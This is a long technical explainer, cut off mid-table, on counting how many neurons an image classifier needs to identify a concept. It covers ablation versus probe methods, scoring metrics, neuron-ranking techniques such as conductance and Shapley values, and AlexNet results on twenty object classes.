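# How many neurons an image classifier needs to identify a concept: ablation methods, thresholds and limits

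## What it means to count the attributes behind a concept

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and outputs a score for each category it has learned, such as "tabby cat" or "ski resort". It computes thousands of intermediate numbers to produce these scores, and many of those numbers may hardly matter for any single category. Since at least 2014, researchers have tried to find how few of them are enough to tell one category from the rest. Their answers vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how they set up the question.

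### From pixels to neurons

Most classifiers in this research are convolutional neural networks. The input is a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. The first layer contains a set of filters, which are small squares of weights learned in training. The network slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. A high total means that this patch of the image matches the filter's pattern. The network sets negative totals to zero. The results form a response map, a coarse grid that records where the pattern occurs and how strongly. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps, so it detects arrangements of simpler patterns. This process repeats through the later layers until the network produces its final scores.

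Much of the early work used AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes AlexNet as having five convolutional layers, with 96 filters in the first and 256 in the fifth. These are followed by three "fully connected" layers, in which every unit takes input from the entire layer below. The first two have 4,096 units each, and the last has 1,000, one per category. VGG-16, a deeper network, has thirteen convolutional layers, with 512 filters in the last.

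Here, a neuron (also called a "unit" or "filter") is one unit of a layer, which in a convolutional layer means one filter together with its whole response map. The number of neurons counted depends on this definition. *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks* (Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem, 2015) treats each position on each map separately, which gives about 660,000 responses to choose from in AlexNet. Researchers who count filters usually reduce each map to its largest value, which gives one number per neuron per image. This discards the location of the pattern, but *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) reports that doing so in AlexNet's fifth layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 43.2% to 41.5%.

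### Attributes with and without names

A single neuron's response can be informative. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and kitchens. Its training labels named only scenes, not objects, but neuron 150 in the last convolutional layer responded strongly to airplanes. The researchers used this neuron to classify ImageNet photographs, labeling an image as an airplane if the neuron's peak response exceeded 23.4. This rule scored 85.6% on a measure where guessing earns 50%.

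An attribute here is the response of one neuron, used as evidence about the image. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, used the word in an older computer vision sense, for properties that people can name, and had people label objects with 64 of them, including "furry" and "has wheel". A cat and a dog could share every property on the list, and a simple classifier given the correct human labels still told the 20 object classes apart with only 74% accuracy. Farhadi and colleagues therefore added 1,000 unnamed "discriminative" attributes, which were learned splits of the data that put, for example, cats on one side and dogs on the other. A neuron's response is closer to one of these, because it may help to separate two categories without matching any word.

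Counting neurons is a poor way to count the describable features of a cat, because a classifier usually spreads information about each feature across many neurons, and features that tend to occur together share some of them. Escorcia and colleagues tried to predict 25 named properties, such as "furry", from AlexNet's responses, using a linear formula that forced most weights to zero. Prediction quality levelled off once the formula used about 1.2% of the responses, or roughly 8,000 numbers. The sets of responses used for "furry" and "brown" overlapped.

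### The task and its score

Counting the attributes behind a concept requires a task, which consists of a concept to identify and a contrast set. The concept is a category defined by labelled images, such as an object class, scene, material or colour. The contrast set contains the images that the concept must be distinguished from. Bau and colleagues compared each scene with the other 364, and Agrawal and colleagues compared each of 20 object classes with the other 19.

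Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure here. If 365 scenes are equally common, a program that never outputs "ski resort" is still right about whether an image shows a ski resort 99.7% of the time. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a similar problem for whole networks, where damage that ruins one of 365 categories may barely change overall accuracy, so researchers have to measure each category separately.

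Two scores avoid this problem. One is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the categories' recalls. A category's recall is the share of its images that fall on the correct side of a cut-off. Suppose a neuron has to separate zebras from horses, and the test consists of three zebras and five horses. Sorted from strongest response to weakest, the images are zebra, zebra, horse, zebra, horse, horse, horse, horse. With a cut-off just below the fourth image, all three zebras and four of the five horses fall on the correct side. Recall is therefore 100% for zebras and 80% for horses, and balanced accuracy is 90%. The *balanced_accuracy_score* function in scikit-learn, a standard software library, uses the same definition.

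Average precision needs no cut-off. Go down the sorted list and, at each zebra, note the precision, meaning the share of images so far that are zebras: 1, 1 and 3/4. The average is 0.92. The general formula, as in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, is

$$\text{AP} = \sum_i p_i\,(r_i - r_{i-1}).$$

Here the cut-off moves down the sorted list one image at a time. When it is just below image $i$, $p_i$ is the share of images above it that show zebras, and $r_i$ is the share of all zebra images that are above it.

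The scores diverge as the contrast set grows. Replacing each horse with two horses that give the same response leaves balanced accuracy at 90% but lowers average precision to 0.87. The gap can be much larger at the scale of ImageNet. Gale and colleagues found an AlexNet neuron for monarch butterflies whose results correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 95%. Yet nearly all the images above its best cut-off showed something else, because only 1,241 of the 721,536 test images were monarchs. Whether one neuron is "enough" for monarchs therefore depends on whether the score reflects balanced accuracy or the proportion of images above the cut-off that show monarchs.

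### The formal target

Fix a layer with the set of neurons $L$, a concept $c$ and a contrast set. For any set $S$ of neurons from that layer, let $A(c,S)$ be the score when only the responses in $S$ are available. For a threshold $t$, the quantity of interest is

$$m(c,t) = \min\{\,|S| : S \subseteq L,\ A(c,S) \ge t\,\},$$

the size of the smallest set that reaches the threshold. Nobody finds it by trying every set, since the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth layer alone have about $10^{77}$ subsets. Researchers instead rank the neurons by their importance to the concept, test the top one, the top two, the top five and so on, and report the smallest tested $k$ at which the top-$k$ set reaches $t$. This is the attribute count. It can never be lower than $m(c,t)$ on the same test, and it will be higher whenever a smaller set that cuts across the ranking would also have done the job.

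Researchers can obtain $A(c,S)$ in two ways. They can train a probe, a small new classifier that receives only the responses in $S$, while keeping the network fixed. Or they can use ablation, which means overwriting the responses of some neurons with an uninformative value, such as zero, and measuring how well the network's own later layers still separate the concept.

The number of attributes AlexNet uses for a cat is defined only for a given layer, contrast set, readout and threshold. In the last layer the natural answer is one, because training assigns each category its own neuron, but the 4,096 neurons in the layer just below have no assigned categories. The contrast set matters because telling cats from motorbikes may take very little evidence, while telling apart the cats and dogs that the 64 named properties could not separate takes finer evidence. The readout, which can be a probe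 or the network's own later layers, determines how the responses may be combined. The threshold can affect the count more than the other three choices. For bicycles, Agrawal and colleagues needed 3 filters to reach half of the full performance and 35 to reach 90% of it.

### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

In a toy example, a layer has five neurons, the concept is "zebra", and the contrast set is horses and tigers. Neuron 1 responds to stripes on the flank, neuron 2 to hooves, neuron 3 to stripes on the legs, neuron 4 to a mane and neuron 5 to grass. The later layers output "zebra" when neurons 1 and 2 both respond, or when neurons 3 and 4 both do.

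A set of neurons is sufficient for a concept if the network can still distinguish that concept from others when every other neuron in the layer is silenced. Keep-only ablation tests for this. The set is necessary if the network fails to distinguish the concept once the set itself is silenced, which is tested by removal ablation.

| Set of neurons | Works with only these? | Works without these? |
|---|---|---|
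| 1 | no | yes |
| 1 and 2 | yes | yes |
| 1 and 3 | no | no |
| 1, 2 and 3 | yes | no |

Neurons 1 and 2 are enough to identify a zebra, so the minimum is two. Removing them changes nothing, because neurons 3 and 4 can also identify it. If both stripe neurons, 1 and 3, are removed, the network can no longer identify zebras, although those two neurons alone cannot tell a zebra from a tiger. No single neuron is necessary, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

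A probe trained on neurons 1 and 4 would learn that flank stripes plus a mane mean zebra, even though the later layers never use that combination. Probes measure what can be read from the neurons' responses, while ablation measures what the trained network relies on. The same neurons can have both properties. In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found 20 neurons that were close to sufficient for "ski resort" and also necessary for it.

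Knowing that a set of components is necessary or sufficient is not very informative unless the set must also be small. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a study of language models, notes that a complete model is trivially both necessary and sufficient for everything it does. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which searches for small sufficient sets in simulated nervous systems, reports that they are generally not unique. It adds that a circuit's sufficiency in the model is not evidence that an animal needs that circuit.

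Even "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) illustrate this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a tiny network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute, in order, $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining all six with $\oplus$ yields $x_2$. The first three components also yield $x_2$, and removing any one of them changes the result, but removing both copies of $x_1$ does not. Components 2 and 4 together yield $x_2$ as well, and neither can be removed, nor can both. Yet component 1 yields $x_2$ alone, so a set from which nothing can be removed can still be twice the minimum size.

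Hadad and colleagues also connect the two kinds of set. They define a blocking set as one whose removal makes every candidate circuit fail. In the zebra example, the smallest blocking sets are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}. A sufficient set must contain at least one neuron from each, and the smallest sets that do are {1,2} and {3,4}, which are also the minimal sufficient sets. Their proof of this connection assumes that adding neurons to a sufficient set never makes it fail. Bau and colleagues found that removing the least important neurons sometimes improves accuracy on a class, so real classifiers can violate this assumption.

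Whether a neuron is necessary also depends on whether the network is retrained after losing it. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed neurons from classifiers and then retrained what was left. The networks made up for most losses, but ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 stayed near chance on a ten-category test after losing the 10% of neurons with the largest weights, even with 20 more rounds of training. A trained network may therefore depend on a neuron that it could learn to replace.

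### One cell or many

The question predates image classifiers and comes from an argument about brains. One view is that brains contain grandmother cells, hypothetical neurons that each respond only to one specific, complex thing, such as one's grandmother. The rival view, called distributed or ensemble coding, is that one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several different old women, and only the pattern across the group identifies the grandmother.

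Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the term "grandmother cell" to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the tale, a neurosurgeon operates on Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel, and destroys some 18,000 neurons, all those that respond only to a mother. Portnoy still understands what a mother is but has no concept of his own mother. The operation is a removal ablation. Even in this story, the grandmother-cell view doesn't require a count of one, since many cells could share the same response. Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had seriously proposed the idea in 1967. In 1972 Horace Barlow argued for a middle position, a small number of "cardinal" cells for each percept.

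Neuroscientists never refuted the idea of the grandmother cell. According to Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, it faded partly because nobody had settled whether the cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to grandmothers in general, which is a dispute about the concept and its contrast set. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) argues against the idea that such a cell is necessary for recognition, since it found no reported case of a person losing recognition of a single, highly familiar object. Redundancy weakens this argument, because an injury would have to destroy every copy of the cell.

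In an artificial network, researchers can inspect every neuron. Agrawal and colleagues defined a grandmother-cell filter for a class as one with high average precision against all other classes, and found such filters for only a few classes, including bicycles and cats. Gale and colleagues used a stricter test, in which every image of a category must produce a higher response than every image outside it. None of the neurons they examined in AlexNet's hidden layers passed. For the neuron that came closest, only 8% of the monarch butterfly images produced a higher response than all the images from other categories. Yet at a threshold of 85% balanced accuracy, the attribute count for airplanes in the last convolutional layer of Bau and colleagues' VGG-16 is one.

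## Ranking the neurons for a concept

A layer of 512 neurons contains about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20. A computer testing a billion sets per second would need roughly 10¹⁹ years to test them all, about a billion times the age of the universe. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of work on language models, describes finding the best group by ablation as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without becoming impractically slow as the layer grows. Ranking the neurons by a score for the concept leaves only 512 candidate sets, one of each size.

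Errors in the score carry over to the attribute count. If the score ranks an indispensable neuron fortieth, the count is at least 40.

### Scores from a neuron's own responses

The simplest approach is to treat each neuron as a classifier in its own right. Average precision, defined above, is one way to grade it. Another is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random concept image gets a higher response than a random contrast image. Let $x_i(a)$ be the response of neuron $i$ to image $a$, $C$ the concept images and $R$ the contrast images. Then

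$$\text{AUROC}_i = \frac{1}{|C||R|}\sum_{a\in C}\sum_{b\in R}\Big(\mathbf{1}[x_i(a)>x_i(b)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[x_i(a)=x_i(b)]\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example of three zebras and five horses, two zebras beat all five horses and the third beats four, so the neuron wins 14 of 15 pairs and scores 0.93. Doubling the horses leaves this unchanged, although it lowers average precision.

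A neuron that responds to every horse and no zebra has an AUROC of 0 for zebras and ranks last, even though a probe could identify zebras perfectly from it by giving it a negative weight. Ranking neurons by how far their AUROC is from 0.5 puts this neuron at the top.

Mutual information has no such problem. Let $T$ be 1 when the neuron responds and 0 when it does not, and let $Y$ be the image's category. The score is

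$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T|Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty measured in bits. Suppose zebras and horses are equally common, and a neuron responds to 80% of the zebras and 20% of the horses. Its response has 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.72 bits remain once the animal is known, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. A neuron with the opposite preference gets the same score. If $Y$ covers hundreds of categories, however, a neuron can score well by separating furniture from food, which is no help with zebras. To rank neurons for one concept, $Y$ should record only whether the concept is present.

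Class selectivity compares average responses. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean response to the category with the highest mean response, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean response to all the others. The index can also rank neurons for a chosen concept if that concept replaces the top category. It doesn't measure how reliably the neuron responds. A neuron that responds to one zebra in ten and to nothing else gets the maximum of 1, but its AUROC is only 0.55. Morcos and colleagues also note that a neuron with a little information about every category gets a low index.

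Each of these scores is calculated from a single neuron, so they all miss evidence that exists only in combinations. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, give an extreme case. Each of two neurons responds to half of the images that contain the concept and half of those that don't, but the concept is present exactly when only one of them responds. The pair therefore identifies the concept without error, even though each neuron's mutual information with it is zero.

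### Weights in a linear classifier

A linear probe considers all neurons together. It computes

$$s(a) = b + \sum_i w_i\,x_i(a)$$

and assigns an image to the concept when $s(a)$ is above zero. Researchers then rank the neurons by $|w_i|$, the size of their weights.

A neuron's weight depends on the scale of its responses. A neuron whose responses are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to make the same contribution, so Sajjad and colleagues recommend first rescaling every neuron's responses to a common mean and spread. Weights also depend on the penalty that discourages large weights during training. Suppose two neurons always give the same response and their weights must add up to 1. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, is 1 however the weight is divided between them, so training may use one neuron and drop the other. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared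 weights, is 1 if one neuron has all the weight but only 0.5 if they split it evenly. Training therefore splits the weight, and both neurons may rank below a less informative one. Sajjad and colleagues describe studies that used each penalty and one that combined them.

These weights belong to the probe. A cruder score, which can be computed without a probe, is the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's incoming weights in the network. This score is common in pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. Because it doesn't use images, it ranks the neurons the same way for every concept.

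### Silencing neurons and following gradients

To find out what the network relies on, researchers can silence one neuron and measure the loss:

$$\Delta_i(c) = A(c,L) - A(c,L\setminus\{i\}).$$

Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons of their scene classifier this way. The loss of accuracy has to be specific to the concept. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports that silencing one bed-sensitive neuron in an AlexNet trained on scenes lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms.

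Silencing requires a separate test run for every neuron, but a gradient can estimate the effect for all neurons with one forward and one backward pass through the network. If $F$ is the network's score for the category and $y_i$ is the response of neuron $i$, the derivative $\partial F/\partial y_i$ measures how fast the score changes as the response changes. Multiplying it by $y_i$ estimates how much the score would fall if the response went to zero. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), a version that uses the training loss in place of $F$, known as the Taylor criterion, matched the ranking from single-filter ablation more closely than weight size, response size or mutual information did. The advantage over weight size is sometimes small. On ResNet-18, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports rank correlations with the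 ablation ranking of 0.73 to 0.89 for a Taylor score and 0.66 to 0.86 for weight size.

A gradient describes only small changes, which can mislead. Suppose the score rises with a neuron's response up to 1 and then stays flat. At a response of 2 the gradient is zero, so the neuron gets no credit, although silencing it would remove the whole score. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, address this with a measure called conductance. They start with a black image, fade in the photograph in small steps, and add up the neuron's effect along the way:

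$$\text{Cond}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}\,\frac{dy_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 for the black image to 1 for the photograph. In the example, conductance credits the neuron with 1, the full score. The conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to the total change in the score. (The integral above is a simplified form. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves it equivalent to the original definition, which is slower to compute.)

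Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested how useful the top neurons in each ranking are. They took four sets of five ImageNet categories, chose the top-ranked filters of an Inception network for each set, and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. Guessing among the five categories would score 20%. "Internal influence" is an earlier measure that adds up gradients along the same path without weighting them by how much the neuron's response changes.

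| Ranking | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response size | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × response | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

At an 80% threshold, the count is 10 neurons under conductance, 20 under gradient × response, and more than 20 under the other two. The network, images and type of classifier are the same in every row. The test used only 20 images per category, so small gaps mean little, but the choice of ranking can double the count.

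Conductance measures a neuron's effect while all the other neurons are working. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, instead average over many partly silenced networks. Their score comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among its members:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}.$$

$N$ is the set of all neurons, and $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the neurons in $S$ are working. Equivalently, one can silence every neuron, restore them one at a time in random order, record the gain in performance when neuron $i$ returns, and average that gain over all orders. Computing the exact average is infeasible, so it was estimated by sampling. In SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter, while a method that concentrates on the uncertain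 candidates needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

In Inception-v3, silencing the ten filters with the highest Shapley scores for "carousel" cut accuracy on carousels to 20%, while silencing the ten with the highest conductance cut it to 64%. This test favours rankings that find necessary neurons, but a ranking that does well on it may not find the smallest set of neurons sufficient to identify the concept.

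### Where information predicts damage

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether informative neurons matter to a network by silencing neurons one at a time and comparing the damage with each neuron's class selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was close to zero, at 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, so silencing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Results were similar when mutual information was used instead of class selectivity.

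Amjad and colleagues explained much of this by changing the experiment in two ways. They silenced neurons cumulatively, since the loss of a single neuron often has no visible effect, and they compared whole-network rankings with separate rankings for each layer. They trained fully connected networks on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over 35 to 50 networks per setting. Besides entropy and mutual information, they ranked neurons by

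$$\max_{y} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{T|Y=y}\,\|\,P_T\big),$$

which measures how far the neuron's responses to its most distinctive category differ from its responses overall. They called this KL selectivity.

Across the whole digit network, silencing the neurons with the lowest mutual information first did more damage than silencing neurons at random. It should have done less if mutual information tracked importance. The effect was mild in networks trained with an L2 penalty and severe in those trained with dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training. It arose because neurons in the second hidden layer individually carried more information than those in the first. The lowest-ranked neurons were therefore almost all in the first layer, and the second layer could not work without them.

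Within a single layer, the relationship reversed. In networks that set negative totals to zero, as most image classifiers do, silencing the neurons with high mutual information or KL selectivity generally did more damage than random silencing, and silencing those with low values did less. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of the clothing network, where silencing the neurons with low KL selectivity did more damage than random silencing. The relationship was also weak in networks with sigmoid responses, which vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and in networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales responses during training. It is therefore better to rank neurons within a layer, though these experiments did not include convolutional networks.

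Measuring damage separately for each category also changes the conclusion. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* confirms that selective neurons matter little to overall accuracy in an AlexNet trained on scenes, but finds that the more selective a neuron is, the more its removal hurts the category it affects most. A simple classifier, given a neuron's selectivity for each of the 365 categories, correctly predicted the worst-affected category in 38% of cases, even for neurons from networks it had not seen in training. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable guide to a neuron's importance for a single concept, but a poor guide to its importance for the whole network.

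### Large weights and costly weights

Pruning methods often assume that large weights are the important ones. In July 2026, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* tested this on LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 categories. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, one of the numbers in a filter.

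The researchers set each weight to zero on its own and recorded the network's accuracy. They then compared $S_a$, the tenth of the weights whose removal cost the most accuracy, with $S_w$, the tenth with the largest absolute values. The overlap is

$$\frac{|S_a\cap S_w|}{|S_w|}.$$

The top tenths of two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%. The overlap was slightly above 25% on CIFAR-10, so nearly three quarters of the most important weights were not among the largest. It was 42% for a LeNet-5 trained on images of futures prices. The paper also reports overlaps for lower tenths of the ranking, but they cannot have come from its printed formula, whose values must average 100% across the ten tenths.

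Removing one weight from a large ResNet changes accuracy by little more than noise, so the list of weights whose removal lowers accuracy most is partly random, and this moves the overlap towards 10%. Large weights do matter as a group. Adding the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. In the ResNets, the damage that retraining could not repair came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights.

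These results undermine the assumption that a large weight is an important one, but they concern overall accuracy. They don't directly test ranking filters for one concept, and they don't cover the weights of a probe. Retraining further weakens the link between a weight's size and its importance. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) found a rank correlation of −0.006 between the size of the removed weights and the retrained network's accuracy. A Taylor score also failed to predict that accuracy.

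### Two neurons with the same job

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the task is to tell photographs of 100 zebras from photographs of 70 horses, 20 tigers and 10 okapis, which are forest animals with striped legs. Neurons 1 and 2 are duplicates that respond to stripes. Neuron 3 responds to hooves, and neuron 4 responds to open grassland, which appears in every photograph except those of okapis. The later layers output "zebra" only when all four neurons respond. Silencing a neuron here means fixing its response at "on", so it can no longer prevent a "zebra" output.

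The stripe neurons rule out the horses, neuron 3 rules out the tigers and neuron 4 rules out the okapis. With all four working, balanced accuracy is 100%. Silencing neuron 3 lowers it to 90%, and silencing neuron 4 lowers it to 95%. Silencing either stripe neuron alone doesn't change it, because the other one still rules out the horses. Single-neuron ablation therefore ranks both stripe neurons last, although silencing them together would lower accuracy by 35 points, more than silencing any other pair would.

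Scoring each neuron separately leads to the opposite error. Each of the two stripe neurons reaches 85% alone, compared with 60% for neuron 3 and 55% for neuron 4, so they rank first and second, even though they are duplicates and the second adds nothing to the first.

| Ranking | Order | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 85% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
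| Single-neuron ablation | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 60% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Greedy selection | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 95%, both lists give a count of three, but two neurons are enough. Shapley scores do not solve this problem, because they split the 35 points evenly between the duplicates. Each duplicate gets 17.5, neuron 3 gets 10 and neuron 4 gets 5, so the duplicates still come first. Any score that depends only on a neuron's behaviour must give identical neurons the same value, which puts them next to each other in the list.

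Neurons often overlap in function, though exact duplicates may be rare. In the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to silence about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that studies of selectivity may disagree because they rely on single-neuron ablation, which can give misleading results when neurons are redundant.

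### Greedy forward selection

Greedy forward selection avoids the wasted place by scoring each neuron in the company of those already chosen. Start with an empty set $S$. At each step, try adding every remaining neuron and keep the one that gives the best result:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i\in L\setminus S} A(c,\,S\cup\{i\}).$$

In the zebra example, the first step picks neuron 1, a stripe neuron that ties with its duplicate, neuron 2. The second step picks neuron 3 because it raises the score from 85% to 95%, while neuron 4 raises it to 90% and neuron 2 leaves it unchanged. Neuron 4 is third and neuron 2 is last.

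Choosing 20 neurons from 512 this way takes 10,050 tests, since there are 512 candidates at the first step, 511 at the second, and so on. Single-neuron ablation takes 512 tests, and scoring each neuron separately takes only one pass over the images. If each test involves training a new probe, the extra tests add considerable computing time.

Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*, used greedy selection to shrink whole classifiers. They emptied each layer in turn, restored the filters that most reduced the loss, and then trained the smaller network further. This cut a ResNet-34's computation per image by 28% without lowering its ImageNet accuracy (73.4% before, 73.5% after). For two-layer networks, they proved that after $n$ steps the loss exceeds that of the best weighted average of all the neurons by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. Their version can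 choose the same neuron repeatedly. *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021) points out that this amounts to increasing the neuron's weight. A count of the neurons needed to identify an attribute should therefore include such a neuron only once.

Backward elimination instead starts with the full layer and repeatedly deletes the neuron whose removal does the least harm. This also handles the zebra example, because it deletes one stripe neuron without harm and the other then becomes the most valuable neuron left. But reducing 512 neurons to 20 takes about 131,000 tests if it tries every remaining neuron at each step. Ye and colleagues also show that their guarantee doesn't extend to backward elimination, which did worse than forward selection on both ImageNet networks they compared.

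Greedy removal is instead used to find the neurons that do the most damage when removed together. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* repeatedly removed whichever neuron in the fifth convolutional layer most reduced accuracy on a chosen category. On average, removing five neurons lowered accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. This procedure can still miss duplicates. In the zebra example, it would remove neurons 3 and 4 first, for a loss of 15 points, and miss the stripe pair.

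Forward selection can also miss useful neurons because it scores each one only by its immediate gain. It would pass over both neurons in the pair from Amjad and colleagues that identifies a concept only jointly. Neither improves on guessing by itself, so forward selection would first choose any third neuron that does slightly better than chance. The guarantee from Ye and colleagues limits the loss after a given number of steps, but does not establish that no smaller set would do as well, which requires a separate test.

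## Training a new classifier on the top-ranked neurons

A ranking gives the order in which to try the neurons, but not how many are enough. One way to find out is to train a new classifier on the responses of only the top few and compare its score with that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. Agrawal and colleagues did this in 2014 for 20 kinds of object, and researchers still use much the same procedure.

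### The procedure

1. Run all the concept and contrast images through the trained network and record the responses of one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Pool each neuron's response map to one number per image, either its largest value or its average.
3. Train a linear classifier on all the neurons in the layer. Its score on new images is the ceiling.
4. Rank the neurons by the absolute size of their weights.
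5. Keep the top $k$, delete the other responses and train another classifier from scratch.
6. Score that classifier on new images, then repeat steps 5 and 6 over a grid of values of $k$ to find the attribute count.

Agrawal and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which chooses its weights by minimizing

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i\in S_k} w_i^2 + C\sum_a \max\big(0,\;1-y_a\,s(a)\big).$$

Here $S_k$ is the top-$k$ set, $s(a)$ is the linear probe's score computed from those neurons alone, and $y_a$ is 1 for a concept image and −1 for a contrast image. The first sum keeps the weights small. The second penalizes every image whose score is on the wrong side of zero, or on the right side by less than 1. $C$ sets the balance between the two sums. Logistic regression, the other common choice, turns $s(a)$ into a probability and uses the weights that make the correct labels most probable.

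Step 5 retrains the classifier because weights that suit the full layer may not suit part of it. Suppose two neurons both give 1 for every zebra and 0 for every horse, and the full classifier outputs "zebra" when $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ exceeds 0.6. Zebras score 1 and horses score 0, so it makes no errors. If a researcher deletes the second neuron without changing the weights or the cut-off, zebras score 0.5 and the classifier misses all of them. A retrained classifier can lower the cut-off and separate the animals perfectly with one neuron.

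Pooling limits the tasks that the neuron count can cover. Agrawal and colleagues replaced each map in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer with its largest value. Mean average precision fell from 65.6% to 62.5% when the task was to name the objects in a photograph, and from 47.6% to 25.4% when the task was also to locate them.

The images in step 6 must be different from those in steps 3 to 5. If a layer has thousands of neurons and the training set has only a few dozen concept images, some neurons will match the labels by luck, and the ranking will put them near the top. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of language models, uses a more careful version of the procedure. It ranks units by the difference between their mean responses to positive and negative examples, keeps the top $k$ and trains a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty. It chooses the strength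 of the penalty on a fifth of the training examples, retrains on all of them, and takes the final score from a separate test set.

### Twenty object classes in AlexNet

Agrawal and colleagues applied the procedure to the 256 filters in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, in which people have drawn a box around each object. The classifiers had to recognize the contents of these boxes, which limited how much the background could help. For each of the 20 classes, they pooled each filter's 6 × 6 map to its largest value, trained a support vector machine on all 256 values and ranked the filters by weight. They then retrained with 17 different numbers of top-ranked filters: 1, 2, 3, every multiple of 5 from 5 to 50, 80, 100, 128 and 256.

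The table gives the number of filters each class needed to reach 90% of its ceiling in average precision. The last column gives the range in which the exact number could lie, given the sizes tested and assuming performance rises steadily with $k$.

| Filters needed | Classes | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | person | 11–15 |
| 20 | cat | 16–20 |
| 25 | TV monitor | 21–25 |
| 30 | car, dog | 26–30 |
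| 35 | bicycle, bottle, chair | 31–35 |
| 40 | airplane, bus, motorbike | 36–40 |
| 45 | horse, potted plant, train | 41–45 |
| 50 | sheep | 46–50 |
| 80 | bird, boat, dining table | 51–80 |
| 100 | cow, sofa | 81–100 |

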